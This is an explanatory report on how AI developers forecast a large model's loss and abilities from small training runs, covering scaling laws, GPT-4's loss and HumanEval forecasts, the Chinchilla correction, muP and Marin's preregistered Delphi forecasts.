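# How well AI developers predict their own models' capabilities before training

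## What developers try to predict before a training run

Large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude, are computer programs that write text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Training one of the largest takes months on expensive specialised chips, and few developers can afford to do it twice. So they train small models first and extrapolate to the large one. The loss measures a model's error in predicting text. Developers have become good at forecasting it, sometimes to within 1%, but have had much less success forecasting what the finished model will be able to do.

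### From raw text to a finished model

Before training starts, software splits the text into tokens, which are short strings of characters from a fixed list. A common word is usually one token and a rare word several. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes, step by step, pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training. The model's parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it, start at random values. The model receives a stretch of text and, at every position, assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next, computes a penalty, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the real text more probable. It repeats this with new text, through trillions of tokens.

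Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue any text but has not been trained as an assistant. If a user types in a question, it may continue with more questions. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) describes post-training as "everything we do to a model" after that point. Much of it is now reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces answers or actions and the training program adjusts it towards those that score well. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's models learn at this stage to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants, among other things. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) gives a slightly different account, in which the model gains knowledge in pretraining and post-training gives it access to that knowledge.

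In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that developers do not design a capable system from scratch. Most of their techniques, he says, harness an intelligence that comes from "a much simpler and less interpretable process", training a predictor on a very large body of text. Engineers therefore have no design to consult when they want to know what the predictor will be able to do.

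Training compute measures the size of a run by the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it uses. A common rule of thumb estimates this as six operations per parameter per token. Marin, a project of the non-profit Open Athena that trains its models in public, planned to train its largest model on 18.75 trillion tokens. The model has 535 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion of them on any one token, so the estimate is 6 × 23 billion × 18.75 trillion, or about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is close to the figure of 2.7 × 10²⁴ in Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026). By Kaplan's account, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, a limit about 37 times Huxiu's figure for the Marin run.

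### Computing the loss by hand

The penalty in the training loop is called the loss. Raschka explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose each word is one token, and a model gives each word the probability below, based only on the words before it (the figures are invented).

| Word | Probability the model gave it | Negative natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0.10 | 2.30 |
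| really | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| like | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| chocolate | 0.05 | 3.00 |

The last column adds up to 9.90, and dividing by four gives a loss of 2.48. A model that gave every word a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. If further training doubles the probability of "chocolate" to 0.10, the loss on this sentence falls to 2.30.

Researchers also call this quantity cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, here about 12, which means that the model's uncertainty was on average equivalent to a choice among 12 equally likely words. With logarithms to base 2, the average loss is about 3.6 bits per word. Greene shows that this is almost exactly the space a computer needs to store the text if it uses the model's predictions to compress it, so better predictions make the compressed text smaller.

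A model's loss depends on the text it is measured on. Computer code is more predictable than most prose, so a model has a lower loss on it. In *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, Dial (2026) warns against comparing the training losses of two earlier Marin models, because one trained on a mix with more code. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that developers also split text into tokens differently, which changes the loss. Within one company, developers usually address this by measuring every model on the same held-out text, which they keep out of the training data.

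A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. Two older benchmarks, MMLU and HumanEval, appear often in the literature on forecasting. MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and HumanEval has short Python programming problems. A model's pass rate on a HumanEval problem is the share of its attempted programs that pass the tests.

### Why developers forecast at all

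The most obvious reason to predict a model's performance before training is the cost of large runs. An engineer can try twenty learning rates on a small model and keep the best, but OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) calls this "not feasible" for a very large one. The developer therefore has to choose the architecture, data, optimiser and settings using small models and trust that these choices will also work for the large one.

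Hall (2026) recalls in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that the Marin team started training an earlier model, with 32 billion parameters, on guessed settings. The loss began to spike, and the team had to change the architecture mid-run before the model "somehow limped across the finish line". For the 535-billion-parameter model, the team had 768 chips, through a foundation's gift of compute, and a December deadline. Dial budgeted about 25 days for preparation, 80 for training and 15 in reserve, which left no time for a second attempt. This time the team first trained four small models, with 1.6 to 27.7 billion parameters, using about 1% of the compute of the final run, Huxiu reports. The small runs showed an abnormality in the gradients, which the training program uses to adjust the parameters, and the team added a correction to keep the large run from diverging. The team also used the small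 runs to predict the large run's loss, so that a departure from the prediction would be an early sign of a fault. About two weeks after the launch, Hall wrote that the run was going "almost boringly well".

Developers also try to predict capabilities for safety reasons. Several have published frameworks that name in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. One example is the ability to help people with only basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. A developer that expects such an ability can prepare safeguards while the model trains, instead of discovering the ability when the dangerous model is already on its servers.

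In November 2026 Pachocki proposed including loss in safety standards. Each laboratory would adopt limits based on loss and other measurements, and would cross a limit only once its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a set milestone. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing the losses of his company's models, though he also sees drawbacks in basing limits on loss. Under such a scheme, a laboratory would want to know before a run whether the model will cross a limit.

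### Loss, benchmark scores and new abilities

"Predicting a model's capabilities" can mean any of three things, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the others.

Loss is the easiest quantity to predict. It is an average over millions of tokens, so it varies smoothly and has fairly little noise, and it can be measured even in very small models. The Marin project trained its Delphi series of models to study forecasting. According to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, a copy of the project's own description, a forecast registered in advance came within 0.2% of the largest model's final loss.

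A model's score on a particular benchmark is harder to predict than its loss, because the loss does not determine the score. Most tokens in a large body of text have nothing to do with any particular test, so a small fall in the loss could come from better algebra or from better guesses about where a paragraph ends. Raschka cautions that log-perplexity measures next-token prediction, not success at tasks, though he finds it striking how well it tracks perceived performance. The Delphi team used a separate two-step procedure to predict scores on MMLU, HumanEval and a set of school mathematics problems, rather than reading them directly off its loss forecast.

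Developers also want to know which new abilities will appear. They can forecast a benchmark score only if someone has already thought of the ability and written a test for it, and if small models get at least some of the answers right. If the small models all score zero, there is no trend to extend. When OpenAI published the losses of its models, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI, replied that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss, in a remark Mowshowitz reprints. This goes too far as a claim about all capabilities, since OpenAI did forecast GPT-4's pass rate on many HumanEval problems. But smaller models could already solve those problems some of the time, and Yudkowsky's complaint does apply to abilities that no small model showed. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *are emergent abilities of large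 language models a mirage* raised much the same worry, calling arguments from smooth perplexity curves "a precise answer to the wrong question".

### Forecasts, backtests and fitted curves

The evidence behind published claims of predictability also varies widely in strength. The strongest is a registered prediction, which the developer writes down before anyone knows the result, using only information available before the run. This prevents the developer from adjusting the formula to fit the result. OpenAI registered a prediction for GPT-4's coding score. Marin does so publicly for its big runs as a matter of policy, and Hall reports that a model of 129 billion parameters landed within 1% of its registered loss. But there are few such predictions, and a company that registers them privately can choose which ones to publish. Marin gives up that choice by posting its forecasts while the run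 is still going.

Researchers outside the large companies mostly rely on held-out tests, also called backtests. They take existing models, set the largest aside, fit a formula to the rest and check how closely it predicts the largest model's results. *Pretraining Scaling Laws* (2025) does this for mathematics and coding problems, and compares three formulas for predicting the most expensive model's results from those of cheaper ones. The great advantage of backtests is that researchers can test many predictions. According to MIT EECS's *How to build AI scaling laws for efficient LLM training*, researchers gathered 485 trained models for *A Hitchhiker’s Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) and fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws, formulas that relate a measure such as loss to compute, model size or data. But the largest model's results are already known, so someone who tries enough formulas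 will find one that matches them by chance.

A curve fitted to points already known is the weakest evidence of foresight. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits a line with one bend to the losses that OpenAI had published. On this fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The fit is a useful description of what happened, which is how the paper presents it, but it doesn't show that anyone predicted the bend. A line that can bend wherever it fits best will fit many different histories.

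### What it takes to judge a forecast

Anyone who wants to score a forecast needs the exact target, the date, the extrapolation factor and the error.

A forecast has to specify the text or test used to measure the model, because calling the target a benchmark score can mislead. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes Marin's forecast as a prediction of the model's score on a standard benchmark, Paloma. Paloma measures how well a model predicts text from many sources, so Marin forecast loss rather than success at tasks.

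The date of a forecast matters because prediction gets easier once a run is under way. *A Hitchhiker's Guide* finds that researchers can generally estimate the final loss from about a third of the way through training. Forecasting at that point may be good engineering practice, but it is much easier than forecasting before training starts.

The extrapolation factor is the compute of the predicted run divided by that of the largest run in the fit. For the 535-billion-parameter model, it was about 300. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) uses synthetic data to show how a forecast's uncertainty grows with this factor, even when the formula is right. A change in the data or the optimiser between the small runs and the large one can also alter the curve itself.

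Developers usually measure error as the gap between prediction and result, as a percentage of the result. This can make a forecast look better than it is, because text is never fully predictable and so part of the loss is irreducible, however much compute is used. If the forecast is 2.00, the result 2.02 and the irreducible part 1.70, the error is 1% of the whole loss but 6% of the part that compute can affect. A forecast can also be close by luck. *A Hitchhiker's Guide* puts the effect of random starting values alone at up to 4% of the loss, so a miss of 0.2% is impressive only if the developer's own runs vary much less than that. The Delphi team repeated its larger runs from several random starts, which makes it possible to check how much they vary.

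A careful forecaster also states beforehand how large an error to expect, but standard statistical methods give ranges that are too narrow. In a simulation in *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, intervals meant to contain all the results 95% of the time did so in only 61% of cases at scales larger than those in the fit. Marin's forecast for its 535-billion-parameter model is hard to test because, as Open Athena announced, the team would keep improving the model during the run. Open Athena therefore called the prediction a lower bound on performance. A disappointing result would count against the forecast, but a good one could be due to the formula or the improvements, and the final number alone isn't enough to tell which.

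People who disagree about how abruptly AI will advance often also disagree about what kind of process training is. Some compare it to engineering, in which the builder knows roughly what a machine will do before it exists. Others compare it to evolution, which produced eyes and brains without any forecast. How much developers have correctly predicted about their models is part of the evidence in this dispute.

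## Predicting the loss of a large run from small ones

When developers increase a model's size, data and training compute together, its loss falls along a smooth curve. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found this pattern in models with anywhere from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. (Jared Kaplan is the same Kaplan who is now at Anthropic.)

### Fitting and extending the curve

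To extend such a curve to a large run, a team first fixes the recipe, including rules for how the settings change with model size. It then trains a series of small models with that recipe and measures the final loss of each on the same held-out text. Next it fits a formula to the results, typically

L(C) = aC^b + c

and finally it enters the compute of the large run for C and reads off the loss.

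If C is expressed as a fraction of the large run's compute, the large run has C = 1, and a run with a ten-thousandth of its compute has C = 10⁻⁴. The constant c is the irreducible loss, and aC^b is the part that more compute can reduce. Since 1 to any power is 1, the forecast for the large run is a + c. The exponent b determines how quickly the reducible part shrinks, and it has to be negative because a positive b would make the loss grow with compute.

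Suppose that a = 0.20, b = −0.05 and c = 0.70 (the numbers are invented).

| Compute (large run = 1) | Reducible part | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.502 | 1.202 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.399 | 1.099 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.317 | 1.017 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.900 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 11% of the reducible part. Halving it takes about a million times as much compute.

Suppose the team leaves out c and draws a pure power law through the runs at 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁴. Between these two runs, compute grows 10,000-fold and the loss falls to 0.846 times its earlier value. A pure power law repeats that ratio over the next factor of 10,000, so it predicts a loss of 1.017 × 0.846, or about 0.86, for the large run. The true value is 0.90. This error of 0.04 in loss corresponds to a large error in compute, because the pure power law predicts that reaching 0.90 takes only about a twelfth of the compute it really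 takes.

The team could have seen from the run at 10⁻⁶ that the pure power law was wrong, but the difference there is small. The power law gives a loss of 1.106, and the correct formula gives 1.099. To tell the two apart, the team would have to measure the losses of its small models to well within 0.007, and repeated runs from different random starting values can differ by more than that.

Kaplan and colleagues originally fitted a pure power law in compute, with an exponent of about −0.05 and no constant. They noted that the curve would have to flatten before the loss reached zero. Most later forecasts include a constant.

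### GPT-4's loss forecast

OpenAI used the formula with the constant to forecast GPT-4's final loss on the company's internal codebase, which was not in the training data. It fitted the curve to models trained by the same method with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. (The better-known figure of 1/1,000 is for the forecast of GPT-4's pass rate on coding problems.) OpenAI made the loss forecast shortly after the run started, without using any partial results from it.

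OpenAI reports that the fitted curve predicted the final loss "with high accuracy" and shows this in a graph, but gives no figure for the error. The graph shows compute relative to GPT-4's, and OpenAI withheld the actual amount, along with the model's size and the make-up of its data.

How much this matters depends on the unpublished numbers. In the invented example, a 1% error in the loss is equivalent to misjudging the compute by a factor of about 2.5. A point could therefore appear to lie on the curve in a graph even if the forecast was wrong by enough to matter to whoever pays for the run. The forecast also covered only one company's code, which OpenAI chose because it was a large, convenient body of text outside the training set. Even so, the forecast extrapolated by a factor of at least 10,000, far more than the factors of 100 to 300 in the open forecasts of 2025 and 2026.

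### Getting the small models onto the same curve

Extrapolation works only if the losses of the small models and the large one lie on the same curve, and a run's settings can shift its loss off that curve. The most important setting is usually the learning rate, which determines how far the training program moves the parameters at each step. The model learns slowly if the rate is too low, and training becomes unstable if it is too high.

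The best learning rate depends on the size of the model. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) measured this in simple networks with widths (units per layer) from 256 to 8,192. The best rate shifted about tenfold over this range, and the widest network performed very badly or diverged at the narrowest one's best rate.

A training step that suits a narrow network is far too large for a wide one, because each unit adds up signals from all the units in the layer before it. At the start the parameters are random, so positive and negative contributions largely cancel, and the sum grows only with the square root of the width. A training step changes the parameters in a coordinated way, so the effects of these changes add up and grow with the width itself.

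The maximal update parametrisation, or muP, corrects for this by scaling each layer's starting values and learning rate with the width. With Adam, a common optimiser, it makes the learning rate of the inner layers inversely proportional to the width. A training step then has about the same effect at every width, and the best settings for a small model are close to the best for a large one. Developers can tune the small model and copy its settings to the large one.

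*Tensor Programs V* tuned the settings on a model of 40 million parameters and copied them to one of 6.7 billion. The large model beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning used only 7% as much computation as pretraining. But the theory covers only width. The evidence that settings transfer across depth, batch size (how much text the model processes before each adjustment) and length of training is experimental. Settings that prevent a model from memorising its data, such as weight decay, do not transfer.

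Newer recipes add their own rules. Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, which describes one of the smaller Delphi models, gives a correction that multiplies the learning rate by (2.5 billion / T)^0.3, where T is the number of training tokens. For the largest Delphi model, which FriendliAI lists at 628 billion tokens, this correction alone reduces the rate to about a fifth of its uncorrected value.

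Such rules still need a well-tuned small model to start from. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models of up to 268 million. When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, they found no scaling law. With 64 they found one, but it extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only with 256. Small models were much more sensitive to their settings than larger ones. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best possible loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

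This sensitivity can bias a forecast. If a team tunes all its models equally carelessly, the smallest models' losses rise the most, so the fitted curve is too steep and predicts too low a loss for the large run. Tuning small models thoroughly takes little compute. Lourie and colleagues estimate that a single run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million.

### How the models of 2020 and 2021 came to read too little

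A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. The best-known mistake in extrapolating from small runs was Kaplan and colleagues' conclusion that most additional compute should go into larger models, with the number of parameters growing as C^0.73 and the number of tokens only as C^0.27, where C is compute. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that both should grow roughly as C^0.5. For a thousandfold increase in compute, the first rule calls for a model 155 times as large and about 6 times as much text, while the second calls for increasing both about 32 times.

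Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models and used three methods to estimate the best way to divide compute between model size and training tokens. In the method that is easiest to picture, they trained models of many sizes at each of nine compute budgets. On a fixed budget, a larger model trains on fewer tokens, so the loss is high for very small and very large models and lowest in between. They found the model size with the lowest loss at each budget and extrapolated the trend to larger budgets.

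They also fitted a formula that separates model size N from the number of tokens D:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is again a constant. The second term is the penalty for having a finite model, and the third is the penalty for training it on finite text. Compute is about 6ND, so a developer with fixed compute can lower one penalty only by raising the other. When compute is split to minimize the loss, N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the reducible loss falls as C^(−αβ/(α+β)). The simpler formula L(C) = aC^b + c therefore describes models trained with this split at every size. Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted values put b near −0.16. Kaplan's −0.05 gives a much flatter curve, at least partly because Kaplan's formula has no constant.

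According to the new rule, the largest models of the time were much too big for the text they had read.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| MT-NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

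As a test, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with about as much compute as Gopher, DeepMind's earlier model, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as much text. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher and the other three models on a wide range of benchmarks.

Kaplan and colleagues drew the wrong conclusion from their small runs, and Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning-rate schedule was the cause. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually over a run, which improves the final loss. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every model, so a short run ended before its learning rate had come down, which made training on less text look worse than it was.

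In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested this explanation by reproducing the older result and then changing one thing at a time, over more than 900 runs. Their exponent for model size started at 0.86, close to the 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues had obtained before adjusting for batch size. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the compute of the model's last layer, which hardly matters in a large model but is most of the compute in the smallest ones. Including it lowered the exponent to 0.70. Shortening the warm-up, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises from zero, brought the exponent to 0.60. The original warm-up was so long that some small models should have finished training before it ended. Matching the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run, which Hoffmann and colleagues had thought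 essential, only brought the exponent to 0.57. Tuning the learning rate, batch size and one other optimiser setting for each model size brought it to 0.52, and to 0.50 on a second dataset, even without lowering the learning rate during the run.

Hoffmann and colleagues reached the right answer, but their explanation was largely wrong. The causes Porian and colleagues identified all distorted the small runs more than the large ones, and extrapolating from the small runs magnified the distortion.

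The learning-rate schedule does matter for predicting the loss itself. When Lourie and colleagues lowered the rate during each run, the squared error of their extrapolated losses fell by 98%. A team that lowers the rate in only its small runs or only its large one is comparing points from two different curves.

An accurate loss forecast would not have revealed that GPT-3 and Gopher were trained on too little text for their size. If the small models used to fit the curve were also trained on too little text, the curve can still correctly predict the large model's loss. It predicts the result of one training recipe, and the team needs other experiments to find out whether a better one exists.

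The best ratio of tokens to parameters can differ from 20. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the DeepMind results, cites several studies that also found that, as compute increases, parameters and tokens should grow in roughly equal proportion. In one of them, however, the best ratio depended on the quality of the data and was lower for better text.

### Many curves fit the same points

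Even with clean small runs, a team still has to choose a curve to fit to them. The usual fitting program starts from a few thousand guesses at the formula's parameters, improves each one step by step, and returns the best result. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) examined how much this curve differs from others that fit the small runs at least as well. They used four published series of models, including Delphi, Meta's Llama 3 and the DeepMind runs, and extended the curves to 300 times the largest compute in each series. The compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146 between the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves.

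Part of this spread arises because the usual program does not find the best fit. On the four series, its error on the small runs was 2% to 180% above the minimum. Better optimisation would reduce the spread but not eliminate it. On synthetic data, Mlodozeniec and Frei proved that two curves were both within 1% of the best possible fit, yet the compute they implied differed 75-fold.

These factors matter less for predicting the loss itself, because the curve is so flat at large scale that a big difference in compute corresponds to a small difference in loss, as in the worked example. They also describe the extremes among acceptable curves, not the typical error. But developers use scaling laws to decide how much compute to buy, and for that purpose the ambiguity is serious. It is also hard for outsiders to check. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed more than 50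 papers on scaling and found that most left out details needed to reproduce the fit.

Much of the difficulty comes from the irreducible loss, which is hard to estimate from small models because their losses are far above it. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the same law to independent sets of 128 runs at each of four sizes, the curves agreed near the data, but the estimates of the irreducible loss varied widely.

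The same team showed how this can affect a design decision. Language models contain normalisation layers, which keep the signals inside the network at a manageable size, and engineers can put them before or after the main operations of each block. Putting them before gave a lower loss at the sizes the team tested. Curves fitted with a separate irreducible loss for each design predicted that putting them after would give a lower loss at some larger size, but curves fitted with a shared irreducible loss predicted that it never would. The team could not tell from the small runs which assumption was right. It recommended putting the layers before, partly because the other design was harder to tune at every size.

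In practice, the fitted constant E depends on how a team trains its models as well as on the text. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that E should correspond to the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability that would remain even for a perfect predictor. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) limited models to 200 million tokens of text and estimated the loss they would reach with unlimited parameters. With a carefully tuned recipe, the fitted limit was 3.43. Averaging the predictions of more and more models trained separately on the same text lowered the limit to 3.34, and further tuning lowered it to 3.27. With so little data, each limit includes a penalty for scarce text as well as the unpredictability of language, but the lower limits show that a better method could remove some of the loss that appeared irreducible in the first fit.

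Kim and colleagues also found a case in which the usual formula fails, because it assumes that more parameters always lower the loss. Under a standard recipe that repeats the same text many times, the loss eventually rises again as the model grows, because the model starts to memorise its data. This failure may become a practical problem for forecasters, since the compute developers use for pretraining grows about fourfold a year, while the supply of web text grows by only about 3%.

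Smaller errors also occur within the normal range. *Skaling* (2026) tests Hoffmann's formula on a grid of model sizes and amounts of data. The formula is accurate in the middle of the grid but wrong by several percent in the corners, where a model is very large or very small for its amount of data. The formula treats the penalties for limited model size and limited data as independent, but in the experiments they interact.

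A forecast also depends on the text used to measure the loss. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) compares models trained with between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOP and finds that added compute lowers the loss faster on some kinds of text than on others. A team that correctly predicts its model's average loss therefore cannot assume that the same curve holds for, say, medical text.

### Forecasts published in 2025 and 2026

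Several developers of open models have described their forecasts in more detail than OpenAI did for GPT-4. The Chinese developer Inclusion AI built what it calls a wind tunnel for its Ling 2.0 models, the largest of which has a trillion parameters. Its paper *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) describes the wind tunnel as a standard set of five training runs, with models of 500 million to 8 billion parameters. The team uses formulas fitted to earlier experiments to set each model's size, amount of training text, learning rate and batch size. To judge a new design, it runs the set with and without the change and compares the two loss curves. It then extrapolates the findings a hundredfold to the trillion-parameter model.

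Inclusion AI states that this procedure predicts final training loss to within 0.01. It does not say which runs this covers or how far beyond the fitted range they were, so the claim is weaker evidence than a predicted and an actual loss for a named model would be. Using the wind tunnel to choose between two designs is also easier than making a full forecast, because the team needs only the difference between their curves, and an error that affects both equally does not change that difference.

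The Marin team registered a predicted loss of 2.252 for a mixture-of-experts model before training it with 10²³ FLOP (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*). A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters on each token, in this case 16 billion of 129 billion. The final loss was lower than predicted.

Marin's Delphi models allow a closer check because the project released both the small and the large runs. The small runs used between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The team then trained three models at 10²¹ FLOP, three at 10²² and one at 10²³. It had predicted the largest run's loss to within 0.2%, which is at most 0.006 for a loss between 2 and 3. *Meta Models* (2026) compares several forecasting methods on these seven runs and reports an average error of 0.018 for the Delphi team's own forecast. If both figures refer to the same text, the team's forecasts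 for the other six runs were off by about 0.02 on average, which is still less than 1% of the loss, and the well-known forecast for the largest run was more accurate than is usual for the method.

*Meta Models* also gives results for Hoffmann's formula, fitted in the standard way to 81 of the small runs. The formula's average error on the same seven models was 0.149, about eight times the Delphi team's. A machine-learning model trained to correct the formula's errors reduced the average to 0.009, but it missed the largest run by 0.032. Its makers also already had the results when they tested it. The Delphi team had also extrapolated from small runs made with the Delphi recipe, so most of its advantage over the standard fit must have come from its choice of formula and fitting method.

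## GPT-4's registered forecast of coding ability

OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's pass rate on HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python problems, because a forecast of the loss on a body of code doesn't show how often the model will write a program that works. It extrapolated from models trained with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI registered the forecast before GPT-4 finished training, and states that it used only information available before training began. Outsiders can't verify this, because the forecast and the result appeared in the same report.

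### From token losses to pass rates

The formula was

−E[log(pass rate)] = αC^(−k)

where C is training compute, α and k are positive constants fitted to the small models, and E is the average over a set of problems. A problem that the model always solves contributes 0 to this average. One that it solves half the time contributes 0.69, and one that it solves once in a hundred attempts contributes 4.61. Lower is better, as with loss. On a graph with logarithmic axes the formula is a straight line, so the team could draw a line through the small models and extend it to GPT-4.

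The logarithm links the pass rate to the loss. Suppose a correct program is 50 tokens long and the model has to get every token right. If it gives each correct token a probability of 0.90, it writes the whole program correctly about 0.5% of the time. At 0.95 it succeeds 8% of the time, and at 0.99, 61%. These probabilities multiply, so their logarithms add, and the negative logarithm of the pass rate is the sum of the losses on the 50 tokens. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses this argument to derive a formula much like OpenAI's. If the loss on every token falls as a power law with the same exponent, the sum does too.

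The derivation also explains why the formula has no constant for irreducible loss. Hu and colleagues assume that a good enough model could solve the problem every time, so the loss approaches zero as models improve. The argument is only approximate, because most problems have many correct solutions and a model can reach any of them.

### The problems OpenAI left out

The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the formula can't include a problem that a small model never solves. Very low pass rates also take many attempts to measure. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts needs, on average, 10,000 attempts for its first success. OpenAI therefore restricted the fit to problems that every model in it solved at least once, given many attempts.

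OpenAI left out the 15 hardest of HumanEval's 164 problems, sorted the rest into six buckets by how well smaller models did on them, and made a forecast for each bucket. Averaging within a bucket helps because progress on a single problem can be erratic, and a larger model occasionally does worse than a smaller one.

The report graphs only the third-easiest bucket, where OpenAI calls the predictions "very accurate". It says the predictions for the other five were almost as good, except on the easiest problems, where GPT-4 fell short of the forecast. It gives no numerical error for any bucket and no values for α and k. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes the methodology as undisclosed. That is a little harsh because OpenAI published the formula, but nobody outside the company can repeat the fit.

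OpenAI doesn't explain the miss on the easiest bucket. One possible cause is that the formula has no constant term, so its forecast can approach zero even when the actual average can't. If one of a bucket's 25 problems has such ambiguous instructions that even an excellent model passes only half the time, the average negative logarithm cannot fall below 0.69/25, or about 0.03. That amount is negligible in a bucket where the average is still 2 but large relative to a forecast already close to zero.

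The 15 missing problems are a more serious limitation. OpenAI hypothesised that the formula holds for every problem in HumanEval, but it could not use its forecast to test this on problems that the small models never solved, which are the ones most like a new ability.

### Why this was not a forecast of the 67% score

GPT-4 scored 67.0% on HumanEval, compared with 48.1% for GPT-3.5. OpenAI published no forecast of GPT-4's score, and its bucket forecasts do not imply one. The score is in effect the average pass rate across problems, while OpenAI forecast the average logarithm of the pass rate, which gives far more weight to hard problems.

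| Case | Pass rate on A | Pass rate on B | Mean negative logarithm | Average pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.90 | 0.01 | 2.36 | 0.455 |
| Large model, better at B | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.20 | 0.50 |
| Large model, better at A | 0.99 | 0.01 | 2.31 | 0.50 |
| Large model, equally good at both | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.30 |

Raising the pass rate on problem B from 0.01 to 0.10 halves the forecast quantity but raises the average pass rate by less than five percentage points. If the same rise in the average came from problem A, the forecast quantity would barely change. A correct forecast of 1.20 is also compatible with an average pass rate of 0.50 or 0.30.

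The forecast does set a minimum for the average pass rate. Reversing the sign and the logarithm turns 1.20 into 0.30, which is the geometric mean of the pass rates, and a geometric mean is never higher than the ordinary average. A developer who trusted such a forecast could therefore promise an average pass rate of at least 30% on these two problems, but could not promise a particular score. The 15 excluded problems add up to nine percentage points of uncertainty to the score on the full benchmark, since GPT-4 might have solved all of them or none.

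### A test on small open models

Hu and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University, tried to reproduce this kind of forecast publicly. They trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, one on code alone and one on a mixture of code and other text. They then fitted curves to the results of the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and used the curves to predict the scores of the largest models.

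Small models have pass rates so low that an ordinary test records them as zero. Hu and colleagues' method, PassUntil, keeps sampling answers to a problem until one or two pass, or until a limit such as 100,000 attempts. The score is the number of passes divided by the number of attempts. A model that first succeeds on its 4,000th attempt scores 0.00025, and a larger model that needs 1,000 attempts scores 0.001. A test with 20 attempts per problem would probably give both models zero and miss the improvement.

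The team's simpler forecast fitted one curve to the average pass rate on the whole benchmark. The team also fitted a separate curve to each problem and averaged the predictions, because easy problems approach 100% while hard ones are still near zero. For problems that were too hard for the small models even with PassUntil, the team predicted the large model's loss on a correct answer and converted it into a pass rate, using the relationship between loss and pass rate on easier problems.

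Besides HumanEval, the tests included Date Understanding, which has questions about calendar dates, and Emoji Movie, in which the model names a film from a string of emojis.

| Test | Actual pass rate | One curve for the benchmark | One curve per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code-only series | 5.99% | 6.55% (9% too high) | 5.987% (0.05% too low) |
| HumanEval, mixed series | 4.28% | 5.19% (21% too high) | 4.40% (3% too high) |
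| Date Understanding, mixed series | 0.346% | 0.377% (9% too high) | 0.352% (2% too high) |
| Emoji Movie, mixed series | 0.261% | 0.238% (9% too low) | 0.311% (19% too high) |

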